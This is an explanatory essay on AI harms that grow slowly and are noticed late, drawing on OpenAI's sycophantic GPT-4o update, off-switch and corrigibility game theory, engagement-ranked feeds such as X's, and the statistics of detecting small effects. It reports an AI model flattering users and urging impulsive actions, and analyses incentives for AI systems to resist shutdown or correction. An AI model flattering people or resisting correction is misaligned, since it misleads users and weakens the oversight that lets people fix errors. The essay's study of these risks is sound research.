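# Slow, widespread harms from AI that are noticed only when they are hard to reverse

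## Why a value error must be noticed before it can be corrected

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are accidents, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a program leaking private records, and an investigator can start from the event. Other harms build up without any single event to investigate. A system that millions of people use every day can push each of them slightly in a direction they would not choose, and the effect can grow for years before anyone measures it. The usual remedy for a faulty machine, finding the fault and fixing it, works only if someone finds the fault while a fix is still practical.

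In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this change, together with others, weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, all with the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI saw the problem over the weekend after the launch and began to withdraw the update on April 28.

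### Terms

The April update contained a value error, which is a difference between what developers build or train an AI system to pursue and what the people it affects would want on reflection. The words "on reflection" matter because users apparently did like the flattering model when they tried it. Value errors often enter through a proxy, a measurable quantity, such as clicks or approval ratings, that a system optimises in place of what matters. OpenAI could count thumbs-up clicks, but nobody has an equally simple count of good advice. The result was sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

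A diffuse harm is small for each person and large only when summed over many. If an assistant wastes ten minutes a year for each of 500 million people, no single user has much to complain about, but the total is about 83 million hours. A delayed harm appears long after the system that causes it is deployed, so even one that is severe for each person may go unnoticed at first because it hasn't happened yet. Harms are often both diffuse and delayed, but a diffuse harm may also be present from the first day without anyone feeling it.

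Lock-in happens when a system stays in place even though people know it does harm, because removing it would cost too much or meet too much opposition. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), described an extreme version on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He imagined a society that has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other options, the system could stop them from undoing the change, and almost none of the actors active in the world, including AI systems, would want it undone.

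An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct, change or shut it down without resistance. An early definition appears in *New paper* (2014), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced work by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. On their definition, a corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid proper updates to the goal or to avoid shutdown. Hudson worries about partly completed training, because a system will usually achieve a half-learned goal better by keeping it than by letting trainers replace it.

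Developers already treat corrigibility as a safeguard against value errors. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, places support for human oversight above the models' other priorities. The stated reason is that any version could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people must be able to "identify and correct" these before they spread. Corrigibility lets people correct a value error once they identify it, but even a perfectly corrigible system will act on the error until then.

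### The correction loop and its four delays

The human side of a correction, called the correction loop, has four steps. Someone notices the harm, someone shows that a particular system causes it (attribution), people with the authority to act decide to do so, and then they remove or change the cause. Each step takes time. For the April update, the whole loop took about five days. The rollout began on a Thursday, the trouble was clear by Sunday, and the rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

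Each step in correcting a slow harm can take years, and the last step can become more expensive in the meantime. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that removing a system would avert $10 million of future harm. Removal costs $1 million at launch, and the cost doubles every two years as people build more on top of the system. After t years the cost is 2^(t/2) million dollars, which exceeds the averted harm once t passes 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 years.

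| Years since launch | Cost of removal | Harm averted, if the harm is real | Probability of harm at which removal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | above 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | above 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | above 40% |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | above 80% |
| 8 | 16 | 10 | never |

People who come to understand the harm in year 4 remove the system, because they can pay 4 to avert 10. By year 8 removal would cost 16, so people who come to understand the harm then leave the system running. They haven't made a mistake, since they know as much as the first group did and apply the same rule.

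The last column covers the more usual situation, in which nobody is sure the harm is real. If people think it is real with probability p, removal averts 10p units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than the cost of removal divided by 10. A 10% suspicion is enough at launch, but in year 6 people need to be more than 80% sure. Evidence about a delayed harm accumulates over those six years, but the amount needed to justify acting also rises.

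The deadline depends much less on the size of the harm than on how fast the cost grows. Doubling the harm to 20 units moves the deadline from 6.6 years to 8.6, and a harm of 100 units, ten times the original, moves it only to 13.3. If the cost doubles every year instead of every two, the deadline for the original harm falls to 3.3 years.

All the steps before removal share this limited time. If noticing takes 3 years, attribution 2.5 and the decision 2, removal could start after 7.5 years at a cost of about 13.5, which is too high, so it does not happen. Shortening any of these steps by one year would let removal start after 6.5 years at a cost of about 9.5, just low enough to make it worthwhile. In principle, a faster decision therefore helps as much as faster detection, but in practice detection comes first, and delays there leave less time for the later steps.

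The exponential curve is an assumption. The cost of removal may level off once everyone likely to adopt a system has done so, and may fall if a good substitute appears, in which case the only loss from delay is the harm people suffer while they wait. The 10 units may also shrink over time, because some damage is already done and a system near the end of its life has less future harm left to cause. The argument requires only that, for some systems, the cost of removal grows faster than people's understanding of the harm.

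### What an off switch assumes about the person holding it

Much formal work on corrigibility asks whether a machine would let people switch it off at all. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear when the machine is unsure what its goal should be.

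Their game has a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. The person knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, and its sole aim is to make the person's payoff as high as possible. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
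- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be +4 or −2. Acting at once yields 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 2, a gain of 1 over the next best option, because the person allows the action when it is worth +4 and blocks it when it is worth −2. In general, the gain is the smaller of two amounts: the good that the person would let through and the harm that the person would block, each weighted by its probability (here 2 and 1). Since neither amount can be negative, a robot that serves a rational person never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative, since the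 robot learns from the person's choice whether U is above or below zero.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and also on the person's choosing well. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is best only when the person never errs. The paper's example of a person who chooses badly is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car, to whom the car should not offer an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

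σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how fast the person's chance of saying yes rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person is, on average, no more likely to say yes when the action's true value is higher, the average of π′ is zero or less, and waiting cannot produce a gain however uncertain the robot is.

A delayed harm can lead even a careful and sensible person to misjudge an action's value. Suppose an action's visible effect is +2 and its delayed effect is −5, so its true value is −3. A person who knew both numbers would switch the system off, but a person who sees only the +2 lets it run. The switch works, the machine has done nothing to disable it, and the person has chosen correctly on the evidence available.

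Approval of this kind can also make later correction less likely. The robot in the game treats the person's decision as evidence about U, so it takes a go-ahead to mean that the action was good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a single round and left repeated play to future work. If the same logic holds over repeated rounds, each approval reduces the uncertainty that gave the robot a reason to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists as one premise of this approach that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. When people respond only to visible effects, their behaviour contains no information about the delayed ones.

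*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which of two operating systems is running, and the assistant knows which of the two its code will work on. Compatible code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails gracefully, at −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, at −5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks before running its code, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. In this example, even a perfectly rational person is better off with a machine that sometimes acts without giving them a chance to stop it. Giving the person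 more information does not reliably fix this, and in some of the paper's games it leads the machine to defer less.

In the file example, each side lacks a fact that the other has. With a delayed harm, both may lack the relevant fact, because the −5 has not happened yet. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the person knows. When neither side can see a harm, deferring therefore loses nothing, but it does not help either. Research on the off switch addresses the real problem of machines that resist correction, but it leaves open what happens when nobody sees a reason to correct them.

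### Earlier statements of the problem

David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and by then it is entrenched and hard to control or change. The table above is a small numerical example of Collingridge's dilemma. He recommended deliberate trial and error, with changes small enough to manage, designs flexible enough to revise and decisions spread among many people, so that they learn quickly and mistakes do little damage.

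Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a reason to expect AI to make the dilemma worse. Large-scale trial and error works for goals that can be measured over a short period, such as persuading a person to vote for a candidate, but not for helping that person find out whether the candidate deserves the vote. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Machine learning speeds up progress on the measurable goals, and these proxies gradually diverge from what people care about.

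On Christiano's account, people at first cope by recognising bad proxies, improving them and adding restrictions. Later the systems become too complex for people to judge unaided, and correction itself passes to processes that pursue some easily measured target. He thinks there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while and honest observers will disagree. Later writers have developed this idea under the name gradual disempowerment.

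Carl Shulman disputed the slow version in the replies to *What failure looks like*. He argued that a middle ground between keeping and losing control is unstable. If people have fairly well aligned AI, they will use it at once to build better aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from things like Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they can no longer reverse such things, they will soon lose control almost completely. Christiano had already allowed that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, and his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's objection counts against a long, stable decline, but it assumes that people know what to reverse, and his example is a harm they had already noticed.

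*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but add up to a serious harm. She illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption reinforce one another. The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. A diffuse harm can also be well worth correcting even if it never leads to collapse.

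*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) most directly addresses why people miss such harms. It defines trajectory neglect as underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use, when safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. In one example, a person repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account and learn which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds it harder to consider other explanations. Li, Jiang and Liu present this as a risk to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system.

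They give three reasons why safety work overlooks harms of this kind:

- Salience and observability. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, while a gradual change in someone's confidence or willingness to hear other views may leave nothing to inspect.
- Attribution. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.
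- Measurement. A study of slow change has to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and an average over all users can hide a subgroup that is doing badly.

Poor observability delays noticing, and the attribution problem delays the next step in the correction loop. Trouble with measurement slows both and gives decision-makers a respectable reason to wait. Li and colleagues add that a failure with a clear record is easy to reproduce and assign to a team, while a concern that needs months of observation is hard to fit into the same workflow. Their position paper supports these claims with argument and prior research on social media, and it reports no new measurements.

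### Limits of the claim

A claim of slow harm has to name an adverse outcome and show its connection to the AI system, because a change is not harmful just because it is slow or caused by AI. "Nor is every change in a user evidence of harm," as Li and colleagues put it. People often ask for advice because they want to change, and a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. If a harm would be hard to detect, that is a reason to look for it but not evidence that it exists.

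Developers also catch many value errors early. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model more sycophantic. The company could correct the error quickly because the change in behaviour was large and sudden, and it followed a dated release, so the cause was easy to identify. OpenAI could also decide alone to return to the earlier version, which it still had. It also said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Much of this depended on the change being sudden. If the same shift had come in twenty small steps over three years, each version would have differed little from the one before, and a test that compares each new version with the last could have passed every one of them.

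Finally, an error can disappear without anyone noticing it. Developers often replace AI models, and a new model may lack a fault that nobody found in the old one. This is more luck than correction, and it is least likely when the fault comes from the proxy, because a successor trained on the same clicks or ratings will tend to have the same error.

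## How an engagement target goes wrong slowly

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, for example in a social media feed or a music app. Its operator has to give it something to maximise. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that avoiding bad content isn't enough, because a news recommender that never promotes falsehoods still needs some rule for choosing among true stories. Most large social platforms choose engagement, which is the user activity they can count, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement is a proxy for what users would want on reflection. It is a fairly good one at first, which is part of why its error takes so long to show.

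### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X (Twitter until July 2023) offers the clearest view of how this works, because it has published the numbers that its ranking uses. Its fullest release so far came on 13 August 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (the title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), X builds the "For You" feed afresh in four steps:

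1. It gathers candidates. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others search the rest of the platform and cut millions of posts to a small sample.
2. It makes predictions. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on.
3. It computes a score. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, which may be negative, and adds up the results.
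4. It sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, for instance, and an author's second and later posts lose more and more.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by JOPR based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that a few thousand candidate posts enter this process and 35 reach the user.

In the August release, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Pressing "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234. Suppose the system is comparing a landscape photograph with an angry political claim, both from well-known accounts that the user follows. The example below uses X's weights and made-up probabilities.

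| Action | Weight | Photograph: chance | Photograph: points | Political claim: chance | Political claim: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Total | | | 0.078 | | 0.134 |

The political claim ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to reject it. It scores higher on replies, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

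The weights multiply the predicted probability that this user will act, not the number of people who have already done so. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large negative weight to affect the score at all. After the release, people divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day to correct this.

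Every action in the table is something a user does within moments of seeing a post. The closest to a considered judgment is pressing "not interested", which few people do.

X changes the weights often. The first release, on 31 March 2023, was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company had already revised the weights once by the time he wrote. The revised list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gave 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply was worth 27 likes. In August 2026, a reply was worth 10 likes.

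Mick, a private user, tracks newer releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, and nobody appears to have confirmed his reading. He reports that by a release after 24 November 2026, the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight on a like had risen proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that such posts earn no points for predicted replies, though he could not tell whether X had switched this on. Christiano expected this kind of early patch to a bad proxy.

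The formula also seems to have shifted towards rewarding less deliberate behaviour. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that it did not seem to reward users for merely pausing over a tweet as they scrolled. He argued that optimising for involuntary reactions promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. In the August 2026 code, JOPR found a weight of 0.004 for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post. Unless the model rescales the seconds, a predicted 20 seconds adds 0.08, slightly more than the photograph's total score. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported a further shift in October 2026, towards predicted viewing time and posts that people read to the end.

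Published weights show what a system is optimised for but very little about its effects on people. The system's predictions come from models that learn from users' past behaviour, and Narayanan noted that Twitter could not release those models or their data without violating users' privacy. He added that understanding the feedback between users and the algorithm takes extensive research and experiments.

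### Why an incomplete target helps first and hurts later

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a machine whose target includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. These features all compete for limited resources. The paper identifies conditions under which pursuing such a target without limit makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low. The machine can always gain a little more of what the target includes by taking resources from what it omits, and doing so doesn't lower its score.

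Suppose a feed has 10 units of room to divide between engagement, E, and the user's wellbeing, W. The feed's value to the user is √E + √W, so each further unit of either adds less. The system's target counts only E. The system starts at E = 2 and shifts one unit a year from W to E.

| Year | E | W | True value | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 | |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 | +0.14 |
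| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 | −0.24 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | −0.84 |

For the first three years the system makes users better off, and a careful test during that time would correctly show this. Engagement is scarce at first, so moving a unit into it adds more value than it takes from wellbeing. The gain and loss are equal at E = 5, and beyond that the loss from each further unit is larger.

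The decline begins in year 4, when users lose 0.02, about half a per cent of the total, which would be very hard to detect in a survey. A study that compares year 6 with launch finds no difference, although value has been falling for three years. Users then lose more in year 8 than in years 4 to 7 combined. The company's own measure, E, rises every year, so nobody watching it sees a reason to stop.

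Even a poor measure of wellbeing would prevent most of the loss. If the target gave W half its true weight, so that the system maximised √E + ½√W, the system would stop at E = 8, where the true value is 4.24, or 0.23 below the peak. A system that ignored W would end 1.31 below the peak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can get better results if they can update the target as they go. In the example, they could stop the system at E = 5 if they noticed it had reached that point.

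The example assumes a trade-off between engagement and wellbeing. If people mostly click on things that are also good for them, both can rise together, and there may be no peak or a very distant one. The starting point also matters, because a feed that began at E = 6 would do harm from the first day. The model shows how an unchanged target can produce good results early and bad ones later, but evidence is needed to determine where any real feed stands.

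### What engagement ranking amplifies

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025.

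The researchers express each difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of +0.47 SD on anger means the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the plain feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with plain feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
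| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Readers themselves felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier (+0.12 SD). The researchers had expected more happiness and less of the other three, reasoning that platforms tune their feeds to bring people back. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and it captures a single moment.

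Milli and colleagues observed an algorithm they could not control. A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University avoided this limitation by using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which *Nature* published. The team recruited 2,000 American users for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds: an engagement-ranked feed in the style of X and Meta, a chronological feed, or a feed that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts.

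Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Its users saw more hostility between the parties and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, but they did not post, like or share differently from the other groups. The growth after the election could be a slow harm building up, or it could be a result of the election changing what people wrote about, and the experiment can't separate the two. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to other platforms.

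Both experiments measured emotion and politics. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about a broader set of 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, from a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds against the same values. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that matched them. The suggested explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the platform treats this engagement as a sign that they want more. The account doesn't give the size of the effect, so it can't be compared with the effects in the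 other two experiments.

Three studies using different methods thus found that engagement ranking favours conflict. They measured what the feed contains and how people react to it within minutes or weeks, so they do not show a loss of wellbeing over years. Milli and colleagues suggest that their comparison might understate the long-run effect, because writers may learn to produce what the ranking rewards and users may follow accounts it has shown them. Both would make the plain feed angrier too, so the gap between the two feeds would shrink while both got worse. However, they also note that experiments that changed people's feeds for up to three months have found no significant effect on how people feel about the opposing party.

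### What engagement gets right

The ranked feed also had some benefits for users. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with it than with the chronological feed. Milli's participants also slightly preferred its tweets overall (+0.06 SD). A defender of engagement can add that people's behaviour may be better evidence of what they want than a survey, where they can easily claim to prefer calm and informative posts even if they don't.

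This defence has some force, since engagement seems to track what people want for much of what they see. But for political tweets, the ranked feed served people worse than no ranking at all. The positive average also doesn't show whether the ranked feed is getting better or worse, because it compares that feed with a plain one at a single moment. In the worked example, the feeds of year 1 and year 5 are equally valuable to users, at 4.38, and both beat the feed at launch, but the first is improving and the second is getting worse.

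Ranking by what people say they want can also go wrong, because people may choose a feed that confirms what they already believe. Milli and colleagues built a hypothetical feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. The feeds were also less hostile because they contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level.

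People had only 20 tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. With a larger pool, they might have chosen polite posts by their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side.

Brady's third feed limited the influence of a small number of extreme users, who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, rather than relying on clicks or stated wishes. According to Northwestern University, people who used it saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed and judged more accurately how others felt about such posts. After the election they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. This is evidence that making a feed less toxic need not make it less enjoyable, although enjoyment over two months on a small network may not translate into revenue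 on a large one.

### Ranking by the values people state

If the target leaves something out, one remedy is to add it. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using the same 19 Schwartz values. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses, and the user sets how much to amplify or dampen each value. The system then scores and sorts the posts much as X does, but uses values instead of predicted clicks.

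The researchers tested it on people's own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, the weights came from a questionnaire about the participant's values. In the second, participants set the weights themselves with on-screen controls and watched the feed change. Each person then saw the value-ranked feed next to the ordinary one, unlabelled, and had to say which was which. People could tell them apart, but their accuracy fell as they combined more values, then levelled off above chance.

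Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the old and new orders was 0.06. Kendall's tau is 1 when two orderings of the same list are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.06, only about 53% of all pairs of posts are in the same order in both feeds, so the engagement order is almost unrelated to the order people would get from their own stated values.

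Recognising a feed is a modest test. It shows that the feed reflects the user's choices, which could easily have been lost when several competing values were combined. It doesn't show that people are better off with the feed, or that they would still choose it after a year. The study also shares several researchers with Epstein's and uses the same value scale, so the two are not fully independent evidence that engagement and values diverge.

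Platforms have begun to let users say more about what they want. In *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Meta announced that Facebook users can describe in their own words what they would like to see more or less of, and that recommendations change within the same session. Meta adds these requests to what it infers from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals, so they do not replace the engagement data.

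It is hard to tell whether such controls help. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects from controls that worked. Asking users how they like the controls would therefore be a poor way to find out whether their feeds had improved. Users can also only ask for what occurs to them, and someone whose feed has grown a little angrier each year may not think to ask for the feed they had before.

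## Why thinly spread harm is hard to measure and to pin on a cause

A user may suspect that a feed has made them angrier over the years. Before anyone can act on that suspicion, someone has to measure the change across many users and then attribute it to the feed. Both tasks are difficult when the harm is diffuse, even for honest, well-funded researchers.

### The arithmetic of a small effect

Suppose a system raises its users' distress by 0.02 standard deviations. If distress follows a bell curve, this moves the typical user from the 50th percentile to just short of the 51st, a change nobody would feel.

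The cleanest way to detect such an effect is an experiment that gives the system to one randomly chosen group, withholds it from another and compares their averages. Chance alone will make the averages differ slightly, so the groups must be large enough for the effect to stand out. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and they want an 80% chance of finding one that does (the experiment's power). The number of people that each group needs is then

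n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in SD, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. For d = 0.02, n is about 39,200. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

An effect this small can still matter in a large population. Suppose a billion people use the system, and anyone whose distress is more than 2 SD above the original average needs treatment. The system raises the number of people past that threshold from 22.75 million to 23.85 million, an increase of about 1.1 million. Counting the people past the threshold would be an even worse way to find the effect, because an experiment would need about 294,000 people per group to detect a rise from 2.275% to 2.385%. The system made the difference for about one in 22 of the people past the threshold, but doctors couldn't tell which ones by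 examining them.

The figure of 1.1 million depends on the shift reaching people who are already close to the threshold. If the system raises distress only among contented people, nobody crosses it. By the same arithmetic, a system that lowered distress by 0.02 SD would keep about a million people below the threshold. The calculation is a reason to measure small effects, but it doesn't show whether they are harmful or beneficial.

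Experimenters need fewer people if they know how each person answered before the experiment. If the earlier answers predict 80% of the variation in the later ones, the number needed falls by 80%, to about 7,800 per group. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) relied on this method in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Some people kept the platforms' own ranking, and others got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones.

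Pooled, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one) by 0.027 SD. That is 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, or about as much as it rises in the US in two and a half years on average. By the simple formula, detecting an effect of 0.027 SD takes about 21,500 people per group. The result only just passed the 5% test, and experiments that are too small for the effect being tested tend to overstate it, because only overestimates pass. The extension also did not change what people saw on their phones, which would bias the result towards understating the effect.

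### Averages over people who react differently

An average effect of 0.02 SD may not match the effect on any one user. If a system raises distress by 0.2 SD in one user in ten and does nothing to the rest, the average is still 0.02 SD, and an experimenter who doesn't know which users are vulnerable still needs about 39,200 people per group. One who could identify them in advance would need only 392. The harm is also slightly worse than if it were spread evenly, since about 1.3 million people in a billion now cross the threshold.

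Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If distress rises by 0.1 SD in half of all users and falls by 0.1 SD in the other half, the average effect is zero, and a study of the average could not detect the harm however large its sample. A platform could truthfully report "no average effect" even though about 3 million people had crossed the threshold and 2.4 million had come back below it.

Researchers can look for effects in subgroups, but a study that tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level will find about one false effect on average. Subgroups are also small. In the experiment on X described below, the effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

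### Effects that take years to build up

If a harm builds up over time, a short experiment measures only its beginning. The table assumes that a system adds distress at a steady rate of 0.02 SD per year.

| Length of experiment | Effect by the end | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.005 SD | 627,000 |
| 1 year | 0.02 SD | 39,200 |
| 5 years | 0.10 SD | 1,570 |

A five-year experiment looks much cheaper but is hard to run. The 1,570 people without the system must stay without it for five years, and both groups must keep answering surveys. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 5,700 to the one just before the election. The survey before the inauguration in January received 3,739, less than a quarter as many as the first. People who drop out may also differ from those who stay, although Stray and colleagues found no sign of this in their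 experiment.

The system also changes during a long study. X revises its ranking weights often, so a five-year experiment on its feed would average over several different products. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger concludes that one-off field experiments on online behaviour are less useful than he once believed, because their findings go out of date too quickly.

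Assuming a steady rate also makes the harm look easier to detect than it may be. The loss may instead start tiny and grow each year, as in the earlier example of an engagement feed. Such a harm is hardest to detect in its early years, when it would be easiest to correct.

One way around the delay is to ask about something that changes sooner. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the ranking had no effect on wellbeing or on how meaningful people found their time on the platform. Facebook's researchers decided that they could not rely on such broad questions, and proposed asking instead about specific experiences with content, which may add up over time. Stray and colleagues asked both kinds of question. They found no effect on wellbeing, but the alternative feeds that reduced polarisation made people's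 recent experiences on social media slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on a four-question index. Questions about specific experiences are more sensitive, but recent bad experiences are only a proxy for whether people's lives will be worse in five years.

### Effects on people outside the system, and the loss of the comparison group

An experiment that compares users of an AI system with non-users understates the harm if the system also harms non-users. For example, a system might make its users angrier, which affects the people around them. If it harms users by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) and non-users by 0.08 SD, the experiment would show a difference of only 0.02 SD, a fifth of the harm to users. Detecting that difference would take 25 times as many participants as detecting a difference of 0.10 SD.

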